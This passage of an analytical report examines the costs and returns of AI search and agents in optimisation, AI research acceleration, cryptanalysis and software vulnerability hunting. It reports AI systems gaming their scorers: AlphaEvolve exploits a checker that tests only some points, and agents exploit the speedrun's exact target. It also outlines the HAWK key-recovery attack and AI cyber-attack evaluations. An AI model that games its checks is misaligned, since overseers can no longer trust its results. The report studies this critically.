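Almost all the performance figures come from Google or from customers quoted in its announcements, and InfoQ points out that there are no independent benchmarks. The July announcement quotes 16 organizations and describes no failed searches. AlphaEvolve would be a very good investment if those 16 were among 20 early customers and the other four got nothing useful, but if they were the only successes among 500, the typical customer wasted its money. Some results are also further from practical use than others. FM Logistic's program runs in a working warehouse, while the supply-chain company Kinaxis got its 22% better forecasts in early tests on benchmark data.

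Even an honestly reported figure can mislead if the scorer leaves something out. An evolutionary search keeps whatever raises the score, including programs that exploit a gap in the test. Georgiev and colleagues saw this when a scorer was supposed to verify that a function was positive everywhere but checked only a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve found functions that passed the check but weren't positive everywhere. A company could similarly end up with a program that is fast because it gives wrong answers in cases that nobody tests.

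FM Logistic tried to close such gaps in advance. Its scorer used 60 real tours and subtracted points from programs that overloaded a truck, forgot an order, assigned the same box twice or took too long to compute a route. Trans.info's *FM Logistic cuts picking routes by over 10% in AlphaEvolve ‘global first’* describes building this scorer as a key part of the project. Google's scheduling rule is safe because it only ranks machines that can already run the job, so a bad score wastes capacity but can't break anything.

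A slower check at the end gives more protection against errors in the checker. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used AlphaEvolve to find small networks that serve as components of proofs about hard computing problems. Checking candidates by brute force was slow enough to limit the search, so AlphaEvolve also wrote a checker that was 10,000 times faster, which allowed it to explore much larger networks. A checker that evolves along with the candidates could easily contain an error that favors them, so the researchers verified the final networks with the original brute-force program. This was practical because the slow program had to check only a few networks rather than thousands of candidates.

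For many valuable problems, nobody knows how to write a scorer. Most business software has no single measure of whether a new version is better, and Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve can't be used where each candidate requires a manual experiment. Companies may then settle for a number they can compute. The chemical company BASF used AlphaEvolve to build a model of its supply network that copies the decisions its staff make every day. A scorer can easily measure how closely such a model matches past decisions, but a close match doesn't show whether different decisions would have been better.

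## Using AI to improve AI training and research

AI companies have better reasons than most customers to spend heavily on running their models. They pay only the compute cost of the tokens, can use a new model before anyone else, and have very large computing bills to reduce. AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by 1%, and a saving of that size on a computing bill of $10 billion a year would be worth $100 million.

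Early access to a new model seems to matter a good deal. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, wrote in September that GPT-6 Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release, and that it let OpenAI move some plans forward by six months (quoted in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). He was praising his own company's product, so his six-month figure is weak evidence of the size of the effect.

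Liberty also cites OpenAI's figures for internal use. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. A researcher paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day, so $600 of inference would add 50%. If 1,000 researchers (an invented number) each used $600 a day for 250 days, the inference would cost $150 million a year at customer prices. A lasting 1.5% saving on a $10 billion computing bill would cover that.

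### The price of a 1% improvement

Heavy use doesn't show that agents are good value compared with people. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a way to find out, the expenditure horizon. This is the largest budget at which an agent improves something at least as much as a person would with the same money. If s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x and s_H(x) is the person's, the horizon is the largest x for which

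s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x).

The agent is usually better value than the person below the horizon and worse value above it. Spending includes the cost of experiments as well as tokens or wages.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants can change almost any part of the training program. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

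To estimate what this progress cost, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. Together, those records had cut training time by 9.8% and taken about 142 hours of work, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours spent on the other records from their code. Claude's estimates for the six known records were too low, so METR scaled all of its estimates up by 58%. This gave about 16 hours for each 1% reduction. METR valued that time at $150 an hour and rounded the cost of each 1% to $2,500.

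The true price could easily be higher, because METR left out about 500 hours that one contributor had spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, which is more than the 24 hours that the contributors reported on average.

### What the agents achieved

METR gave six models the program behind record 78, which trained in 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days. Training times vary by chance, so when a solution appeared to make progress, METR reran it at least 40 times.

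GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. At $2,500 for each 1%, $10,000 of human labour would have made training 4% faster. If Opus 4.8 used its full budget, each 1% cost about $6,700.

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human progress:

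| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and the ranking of the two models reverses at the lowest price. The improvements of 1% to 1.5% are more reliable than any of the dollar figures in the table.

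Some of the improvements were also of poor quality. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to adopt, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 found a faster way to load training data, which the maintainer called the "coolest one", but it also tested about 650 variants that mostly adjusted existing settings. Some of the rejected changes exploited the contest's exact target, for example by freezing part of the model just before the model reached it.

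Other features of the test made the agents look worse. METR thinks its setup led them to run experiments inefficiently, and record 78 already included an improvement found by AI. The agents also worked alone, whereas researchers normally work with them.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described METR's tests of public models on skills relevant to AI research, which are also becoming harder to measure. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), tested people working with AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that gives an existing model further training, and METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the study measures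 only the advantage of one model over the other.

### The apple-picking model

Even if an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, ten runs might not bring ten times the gain. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, who also worked on the speedrun study, explained why with a model that treats possible improvements as apples on a tree. An agent picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the rest, while a person is slower but can reach higher. METR calls this a "tortoise-hare" pattern.

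Suppose each available change improves a program by 0.5%. A person can find one for $1,250, while an agent needs only $300 but can find just three. The agent therefore improves the program by 1.5% for $900. A person needs $3,750 to match that, so the expenditure horizon is $3,750. The buyer does best to spend $900 on the agent and the rest of the budget on people, which saves $2,850 compared with using people alone. A second run by the same agent is useless, because the first has already found every change it can.

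The model predicts that a new agent will look worse relative to people after earlier work by agents, but not after earlier work by people. METR's results fit the general pattern, though the limit was less abrupt than in the example. The newer AI models kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, gaining roughly the same amount each time it doubled.

If this analysis is right, an AI company should spend a moderate amount on each of its important programs whenever it has a new model that can improve them further. Running an old model repeatedly would improve them much less. Early access to a better model is therefore valuable in itself, because the first company to use it on its software gets the easy gains before others do.

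A company with a large computing bill also shouldn't necessarily stop paying for agents at the expenditure horizon. The horizon shows whether an agent or a person is cheaper, but skilled researchers are scarce. If a 1% improvement is worth $100 million and no researcher is free to look for it, paying an agent $6,700 is well worthwhile even though a person would charge $2,500.

### What the companies report

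The companies' own accounts suggest much larger effects than the speedrun does. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. According to 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same document, Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase by May. On a fixed code-optimization test, Claude's speedup rose from about 3 times to 52 times within a year.

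The 52-fold speedup was so much larger than the 1.5% on the speedrun because it started from an untouched test program, while hundreds of hours of expert work had already gone into record 78. Gains on the speedrun also came more easily in its early months, when contestants could borrow known techniques and each 1% cost only about $200 of labour. An AI company's most expensive programs are probably closer to record 78 than to the test program.

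Researchers who write eight times as much code don't necessarily produce eight times as much research. METR researcher Thomas Kwa considers the case where every result still needs the same amount of other work. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could then only double the number of results. An eightfold rise in code would mean that much of the new code contributes less than the old code did, or that researchers have replaced some of the other work with code, for example by running an experiment instead of thinking the question through.

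Benchmarks may also overstate how well agents handle real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared two estimates of how long a task agents can complete with an 80% success rate, one extrapolated from benchmarks and the other measured internally by OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

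The best outside evidence on overall progress comes from METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic, summarized in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and it tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On a simple reading, the pace would have risen by only 20% without that assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

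Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of progress due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

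### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, and could grow over time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes such speed limits as a principle for legislation.

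The 14-day wait is good evidence that Anthropic would otherwise start using a new model to work on its successor within two weeks, since the rule would change nothing if Anthropic normally took a month. Sottiaux's account of Astra suggests that OpenAI also starts before release. Neither company has said how much it spends on research with a new model in its first two weeks.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A two-week wait for a new model takes up about 15% of a three-month lead. But it delays research by much less than two weeks, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they lose only about three days of progress by waiting.

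### Costly experiments and research taste

Cheaper tokens would have saved METR little on its agents' runs, because experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The two human contributors METR interviewed had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips and set 25 records between them, at about $300 per record. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The agents ran far more experiments for an improvement that METR equates with one or two human records.

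Researchers call the ability to pick promising questions and experiments research taste. It is hard to score because a direction may take months to show results, and nobody sees what the alternatives would have produced. Anthropic tried to measure part of it using records of real research. According to 智东西, its model's choice of the next step beat the human's in 64% of cases. This result covers only single steps, and choosing what to work on for the next year is a different problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company's agents can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

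Agents do much better when a project has a score. In an AI safety project at Anthropic, agents running on Claude proposed their own hypotheses and ran all the experiments. 智东西 reports that the agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

### From small models to large ones

A speedrun attempt takes less than two minutes, but METR notes that testing a training method on a frontier model may require millions of dollars of computing. Suppose a full test costs $2 million and one in ten ideas that work on a small model also works on a large one. Each success then requires $20 million of testing, 2,000 times the cost of one of METR's runs. A 1% saving on a $10 billion bill would still justify that cost, but the company couldn't afford to test 650 variants. It therefore has a strong reason to use agents first on software that is cheap to test, such as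 the code that serves models to customers.

Some improvements do carry over to other models. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training, was developed for the NanoGPT speedrun and is now widely used. But the maintainer considered most of the agents' changes "less useful for helping out on other models", because settings tuned for one program often suit only that program.

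Large models have begun to improve faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's data on how well 13 of its models predict text from the company's own codebase. The models' average prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. These models are far larger than NanoGPT, so the gains aren't limited to small test programs. The data don't show how much of the improvement came from agents and how much came from more computing power, better training data and researchers' own ideas.

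## Finding weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented two new attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's strongest models. Each had cost about $100,000 at customer prices. One weakened HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, and the other sped up an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected deployed systems, because HAWK was only a proposal and real systems use full AES. The model had earlier found programmers' mistakes in cryptographic software, but these weaknesses were in the algorithms themselves. Anthropic could not expect this work to save it money, as using a model to speed up its own training would.

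The two attacks cost about the same to find. Confirming the first took hours, while the second took two people nearly a month.

### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature proves who sent a message or a software update. The sender signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone who works out the secret key can forge signatures. A large quantum computer could do this for most of today's signature schemes, so in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for additional schemes that would resist such an attack. By May 2026, a scheme called HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review and was one of nine remaining candidates.

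HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* explains that HAWK starts with a highly structured grid and hides it through a transformation. An attacker has to uncover the original grid to recover the key. The best known method searched for the shortest distances between grid points, and the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions it has to search at once.

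Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved that an attacker who knew one extra symmetry of the grid could at least halve the size of the problem. They didn't have such a symmetry, and Mythos Preview found a way to get one. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, set out the attack in three steps:

1. From the public key alone, the attacker computes a second, smaller grid. One of its shortest vectors (arrows from one grid point to another) encodes the missing symmetry.
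2. The attacker finds all the shortest vectors in this grid, which is the slow part.
3. A simple test picks out the right vector. The method of van Gent and Pulles then turns it into a key that can sign in the owner's name.

| Version | Dimensions searched at once, before and after | Estimated work, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211, then 129 | 2^64, then 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 452, then 257 | 2^150, then 2^108 |
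| HAWK-1024 | 940, then 513 | 2^288, then 2^182 |

HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers provided as a target for attacks. They proposed the two larger versions for actual use, and both remain impractical to break. Anthropic describes the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, which slightly overstates it, since the exponents in the last column fell by 28% to 41%. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack is expected to recover a HAWK-256 key in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The old attack would have needed about 28,000 years on the same server, if each step took as long as in the new one.

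Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours. Several agents worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. The researcher who supervised them had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't a specialist in lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Two agents had started on the key idea. One rejected it as infeasible, so a single agent might have dropped it, but the other found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages they agreed that the attack was sound.

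### The attack on seven-round AES

AES encrypts data with a key that the sender and receiver share. It has been a US standard since 2001, and few algorithms have had as much expert scrutiny. The version with a 128-bit key scrambles the data in ten rounds. Cryptographers regularly attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how large the full cipher's safety margin is.

The best attacks on seven rounds are called meet-in-the-middle attacks. The attacker computes forward from the original data and backward from the encrypted data, stores one set of intermediate results in a huge table, and looks for a match with the other. At one stage, the previous attack had to guess a value with 256 possibilities and look up each one. Mythos Preview removed the need to guess by devising a fingerprint of the data, which it named the Möbius Bridge, that is the same whatever that value is. The fingerprint takes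 longer to compute, but the model found other ways to reduce the work that make up for this. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures running time.

The attack is still hopeless in practice. The attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt about 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing under the same key. At a billion messages a second, that would take more than a quadrillion years.

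Claude refused to try at first because it thought an improvement on AES was impossible. The researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote the software that ran its agents so that they would search for new ideas. It made some progress on six rounds, and the researcher suggested seven. Over the next three days, he sent three substantive messages, which told the model to look for hard findings worth publishing and not to switch to another cipher. The messages contained no cryptographic ideas, but without them the model would probably have stopped with most of its budget unspent.

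The model found the Möbius Bridge after three days and several hundred million output tokens. By the time it had refined the attack, it had generated about a billion tokens, less than 1% of what OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes.

### An attack that runs and an attack on paper

A program can test a key-recovery attack by carrying it out. Anthropic's code takes a HAWK-256 public key, recovers a working secret key, signs a message with it and checks the signature with NIST's reference software. If the signature passes, the attack works, and nobody has to follow the mathematics to confirm it. The Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), in *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, reports that a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of Anthropic's public post. HAWK's designers, who had received the attack from Anthropic in June, withdrew HAWK from the competition about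 17 hours after the post.

The demonstration covers only the smallest version. The claim that the larger versions are weaker is based on a mathematical proof and an estimate of how much computing each step would take. But the proof is the same for every size, and a successful run at one size would be very unlikely if the method were wrong.

Nobody will ever run the seven-round AES attack, so Anthropic's researchers ran a complete version against a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key, measured separate parts of the attack on real AES, and calculated the total from those measurements. They wrote the tests in three programming languages to catch coding errors. But according to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), the model had also supplied the arguments that the attack is correct, so people had to work through them. The model found the attack in a week. Two researchers, Nasr and Carlini,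 then needed nearly a month to become confident in it, partly because they had to learn enough cryptography first.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, notes on his blog Cryptography Engineering that the attack would need 2^89 operations, and that an analysis on paper may or may not yield a real speedup once someone works out every detail. He thinks computer-checked proofs could help with results like this. An expert would still have to check that the formal statement describes the attack correctly, as with the Lean proofs in mathematics.

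Anthropic's next results are for LEA, a cipher for small, low-power devices. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needs 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps. Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic had spent less time studying this attack than the AES one but was much more confident that it was correct, because it could run the attack on a random key and check whether the attack recovered that key.

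### Adding people to the bill

Anthropic hasn't published its staff costs, but a rough estimate shows how much checking can add to the cost. The table uses rates of $150 per hour for researchers, as METR did for the NanoGPT speedrun, and five cents per core-hour for servers. It assumes that a researcher spent 40 hours guiding each search and that two people each spent four 40-hour weeks checking the AES result.

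| | HAWK | Seven-round AES |
|---|---|---|
| Model use | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Guiding the model | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Checking | $18 | $48,000 |
| Total | about $106,000 | $154,000 |

The difference is somewhat smaller than the comparison shows, because the month on AES included writing the paper, while the HAWK column leaves out both the writing and the time outside cryptographers spent on the result.

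The Hacker News describes the human cost of the AES result as higher than its computing cost. In dollars, that is true only if an hour of the researchers' time cost more than about $312. It could cost that much at an AI company, where a researcher who costs $650,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $325 an hour. An outside expert might charge $500 an hour, which would raise the AES total to $280,000 and the HAWK total to $120,000.

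Cheaper tokens would widen the gap. If the model cost a tenth as much, the HAWK attack would cost $16,000, or 85% less. The AES attack would cost $64,000, three quarters of it for checking.

False results add to the cost of checking. Green writes that models are much better at producing plausible but misleading results than real ones. If a model made five claims like the AES one, only one of them correct, and each took a month to judge, checking them would cost $240,000. Checking five claims like the HAWK one would take about $90 of server time. The $240,000 is an upper estimate, since an expert may spot some errors on the first day, but anyone with a limited staff still has good reason to start with weaknesses that a program can demonstrate. Verification is already a practical limit for Anthropic, which says that it spent most of its time in the months before July verifying Claude's results.

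The totals also leave out searches that found little. Anthropic mentions improvements of less than tenfold on three other well-known algorithms but does not say what they cost. The Hacker News reports that on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes, and between six and 12 full-strength schemes in the harder group. A buyer might therefore expect to succeed fairly often on obscure ciphers and much less often on one as well studied as AES.

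### What $100,000 bought

The HAWK attack prevented the US from standardizing a scheme that was weaker than its designers intended. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and the designers said this would make it uncompetitive.

Replacing a standard after millions of devices have adopted it is far more expensive than rejecting a candidate. If the replacement would cost $100 million, and there was a 1% chance that nobody else would have found the weakness in time, the search was worth $1 million, ten times its price. Both numbers are invented, and the 1% is harder to judge because people were already close to finding the weakness. Van Gent said afterwards that only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, counted three or four earlier attacks that had come very close, and Leiden University reports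 that a human reached similar results later that week. News of the attack may have helped that person, just as a rumor prompted OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. But NIST's review was not over, so the money may mainly have bought an earlier answer.

Green finds the HAWK attack the more meaningful of the two results. He stresses that it uses no fundamentally new mathematics and combines tools that were already well known. The paper by Straznickas and Weis supports this, since the search method in the second step came from Ducas and the third step from van Gent and Pulles. Ducas argues that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction, because by then one knows where to go.

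This makes the result less original but no less useful, because an overlooked combination of known tools can break a signature scheme as thoroughly as a new theory can. Green expects more such findings in public-key cryptography, the branch that includes digital signatures, because it depends on a handful of mathematical problems that too few people have studied. He is less worried about ciphers such as AES, whose deliberately messy design gives an attacker little structure to exploit.

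HAWK was also an easy target to choose. In a discussion of NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), one participant quotes the agency as saying that a primary challenge was to better understand HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions". The paper by van Gent and Pulles had spelled out what an attacker needed to find. The AES attack had no comparable effect on any decision. Cryptographers learned slightly more from it about the safety margin of a cipher that everyone will keep using.

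Anthropic paid for all of this, rather than NIST or future users. In return, Anthropic gained a public demonstration of its model and early knowledge of what the model could do to real cryptography.

### Findings the companies won't publish

By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had results they considered too sensitive to describe. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

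The statement says that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's existing post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also intend to move their systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

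VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies haven't broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If they are right, performance on this task is still improving at the largest budgets anyone has tried. The companies' belief is the only public evidence for that, and outsiders don't know what the findings cost or how anyone checked them. The government's public warning suggests the NSA took the findings seriously.

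The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, but VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all of them did. Reuters' sources, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused at the NSA's request, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's at a near standstill since November. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. A human came close to the HAWK attack within days, which is some evidence for her view. But VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work, and a pause would mean there are fewer methods to steal.

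According to Reuters, the NSA is also considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, a first look at any significant finding, and limits on what commercial users can do. If the limits were strict, a university with $100,000 might no longer be able to buy the kind of search that found the weakness in HAWK.

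## Searching software for security flaws

Attackers rarely need to break an encryption algorithm, because the programs around it contain so many mistakes. A mistake that an attacker can use is called a vulnerability, a way of using it is an exploit, and an update that removes it is a patch. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the attacks on HAWK and AES, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that it wouldn't offer the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic instead gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could secure their own software and open-source software. Anthropic would pay for up to $100 million of this usage.

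Within weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Anthropic also searched open-source software itself, and it found possible flaws much faster than the volunteers and companies who maintain those programs could fix them. By November it had found almost 38,000 possible flaws, and maintainers had patched 629 of the ones it reported.

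### What a search costs

In Anthropic's searches, described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the model first rated each file of a program by how likely it was to contain a vulnerability. Separate agents then took one file each, starting with the highest-rated, and could run the program to check suspected flaws. A final agent read the reports and dropped the unimportant ones. Almost all of the searches ran without human help after the opening instruction.

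About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so for a buyer who cared only about that flaw, the price was the cost of all the runs. If "several dozen" means 36 to 60, each finding cost at most $330 to $560. Outside reviewers have confirmed about 94% of the Claude findings they have examined, and at that rate each real flaw cost at most $350 to $590.

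The search of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. By the time of the report, FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of the flaws it found, and many more were still going through the reporting process. The search therefore cost about $3,300 per fixed flaw, close to the estimate in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* that finding a flaw worth acting on costs a few thousand dollars.

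Linux was harder to attack. Several thousand scans found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the model couldn't turn any of them into a working remote attack. At $20 a scan, 3,000 scans would cost $60,000. The model did find ways for someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine to take full control of it.

After the free credits, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 32% as much, so the OpenBSD search would cost at most $6,400 today if Fable needed the same number of tokens and its safeguards didn't block the work. The security company Tenable, which tested Mythos Preview for Glasswing, estimates in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that continuous scanning would use about $41,700 of tokens a month for each employee, or $500,000 a year. Tenable may have an interest in a high estimate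 because it sells conventional scanning tools, but few companies would pay even a third of that for every employee.

Many of these flaws were easy to check because Anthropic concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. A standard testing tool detects these errors when the program runs. All 112 flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reported in the Firefox browser proved real. No tool detects when a login page lets in the wrong person, so checking flaws of that kind takes more human judgment.

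### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found good evidence of a jump only in exploiting security flaws, not in finding them. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known flaw, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

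Anthropic gave two of its models the flaws already found in one version of Firefox. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, newly recorded high and critical vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on searches also rose sharply in those months, partly because of Anthropic's credits. If the partners had spent as much on an older model, they might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI also cites the security startup AISLE, which reports that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. But recognising a flaw in a passage that someone has picked out is much easier than finding it in a large program.

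The best test of finding flaws alone may be curl, a program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. A scan with Mythos Preview produced five reports of vulnerabilities, but only one was real, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the scan had turned up more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Curl is only one program, and one of the most thoroughly examined in the world, so less popular software may well have had more flaws left to find.

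Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. A working exploit shows that a flaw is real, which lowers the checking cost k in the cost-of-pass formula. If experts do the checking, that reduction can be worth more than a higher success rate.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Breaking into an organisation takes more than one exploit. AISI tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network, which involves 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, and was still making progress at the limit. AISI found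 that a newer version of the model finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and completed a second network, which no model had done before, in three of ten.

These budgets are small in dollars. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. That is less than a dollar per million tokens, presumably because providers give a discount when an agent rereads its own history. opub's *Mythos found the bugs. Who pays for the fixes?* (2026) lists prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for the later Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.6 cost the same, Fable 5.2 is 1.6 times as expensive, and 100 million of its tokens would cost about $136. At that rate, 10 million tokens would cost about $14, and 30 million, the level below which no model finished the attack in AISI's budget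 experiments, would cost about $41.

Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus, so each run would have cost about $425. With six successes in ten attempts, each completed attack would have cost about $710. Twenty hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour would cost $3,000.

A moderate budget can cost less per success than the largest one. AISI and the security company Irregular measured the cost per success on difficult hacking tasks at various spending limits. As the limit rose, the cost per success first fell because more attempts succeeded, then climbed because more of the money went to attempts that had already gone wrong. Someone with many targets to choose from would stop at the limit where the cost starts to climb and try the next target.

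The networks were easier to attack than real ones because nobody was defending them and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended organisation.

### An inspection for less than £1,000

In a two-week exercise, AISI also tried frontier models on a test copy of its research platform, which had the same alarms as the real one. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that one model found a mistake in the platform's setup that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The tokens for that discovery cost less than £150, and those for the whole project less than £1,000. A basic alarm system detected none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it.

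People's time cost much more. One engineer working full time for two weeks at an assumed rate of £100 an hour would cost £8,000, and AISI used staff from three teams. Asking a model to read the source code ended up needing the most human effort, although it had seemed to need the least. The model produced many reports labelled high or critical, and only an experienced engineer could tell that some described deliberate design choices or problems that other parts of the system already prevented.

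The discovery was valuable to AISI because of the damage it prevented. An attacker would have valued the flaw for the data it could give access to, and someone with no interest in AISI would have paid nothing for it.

### Attackers need one flaw

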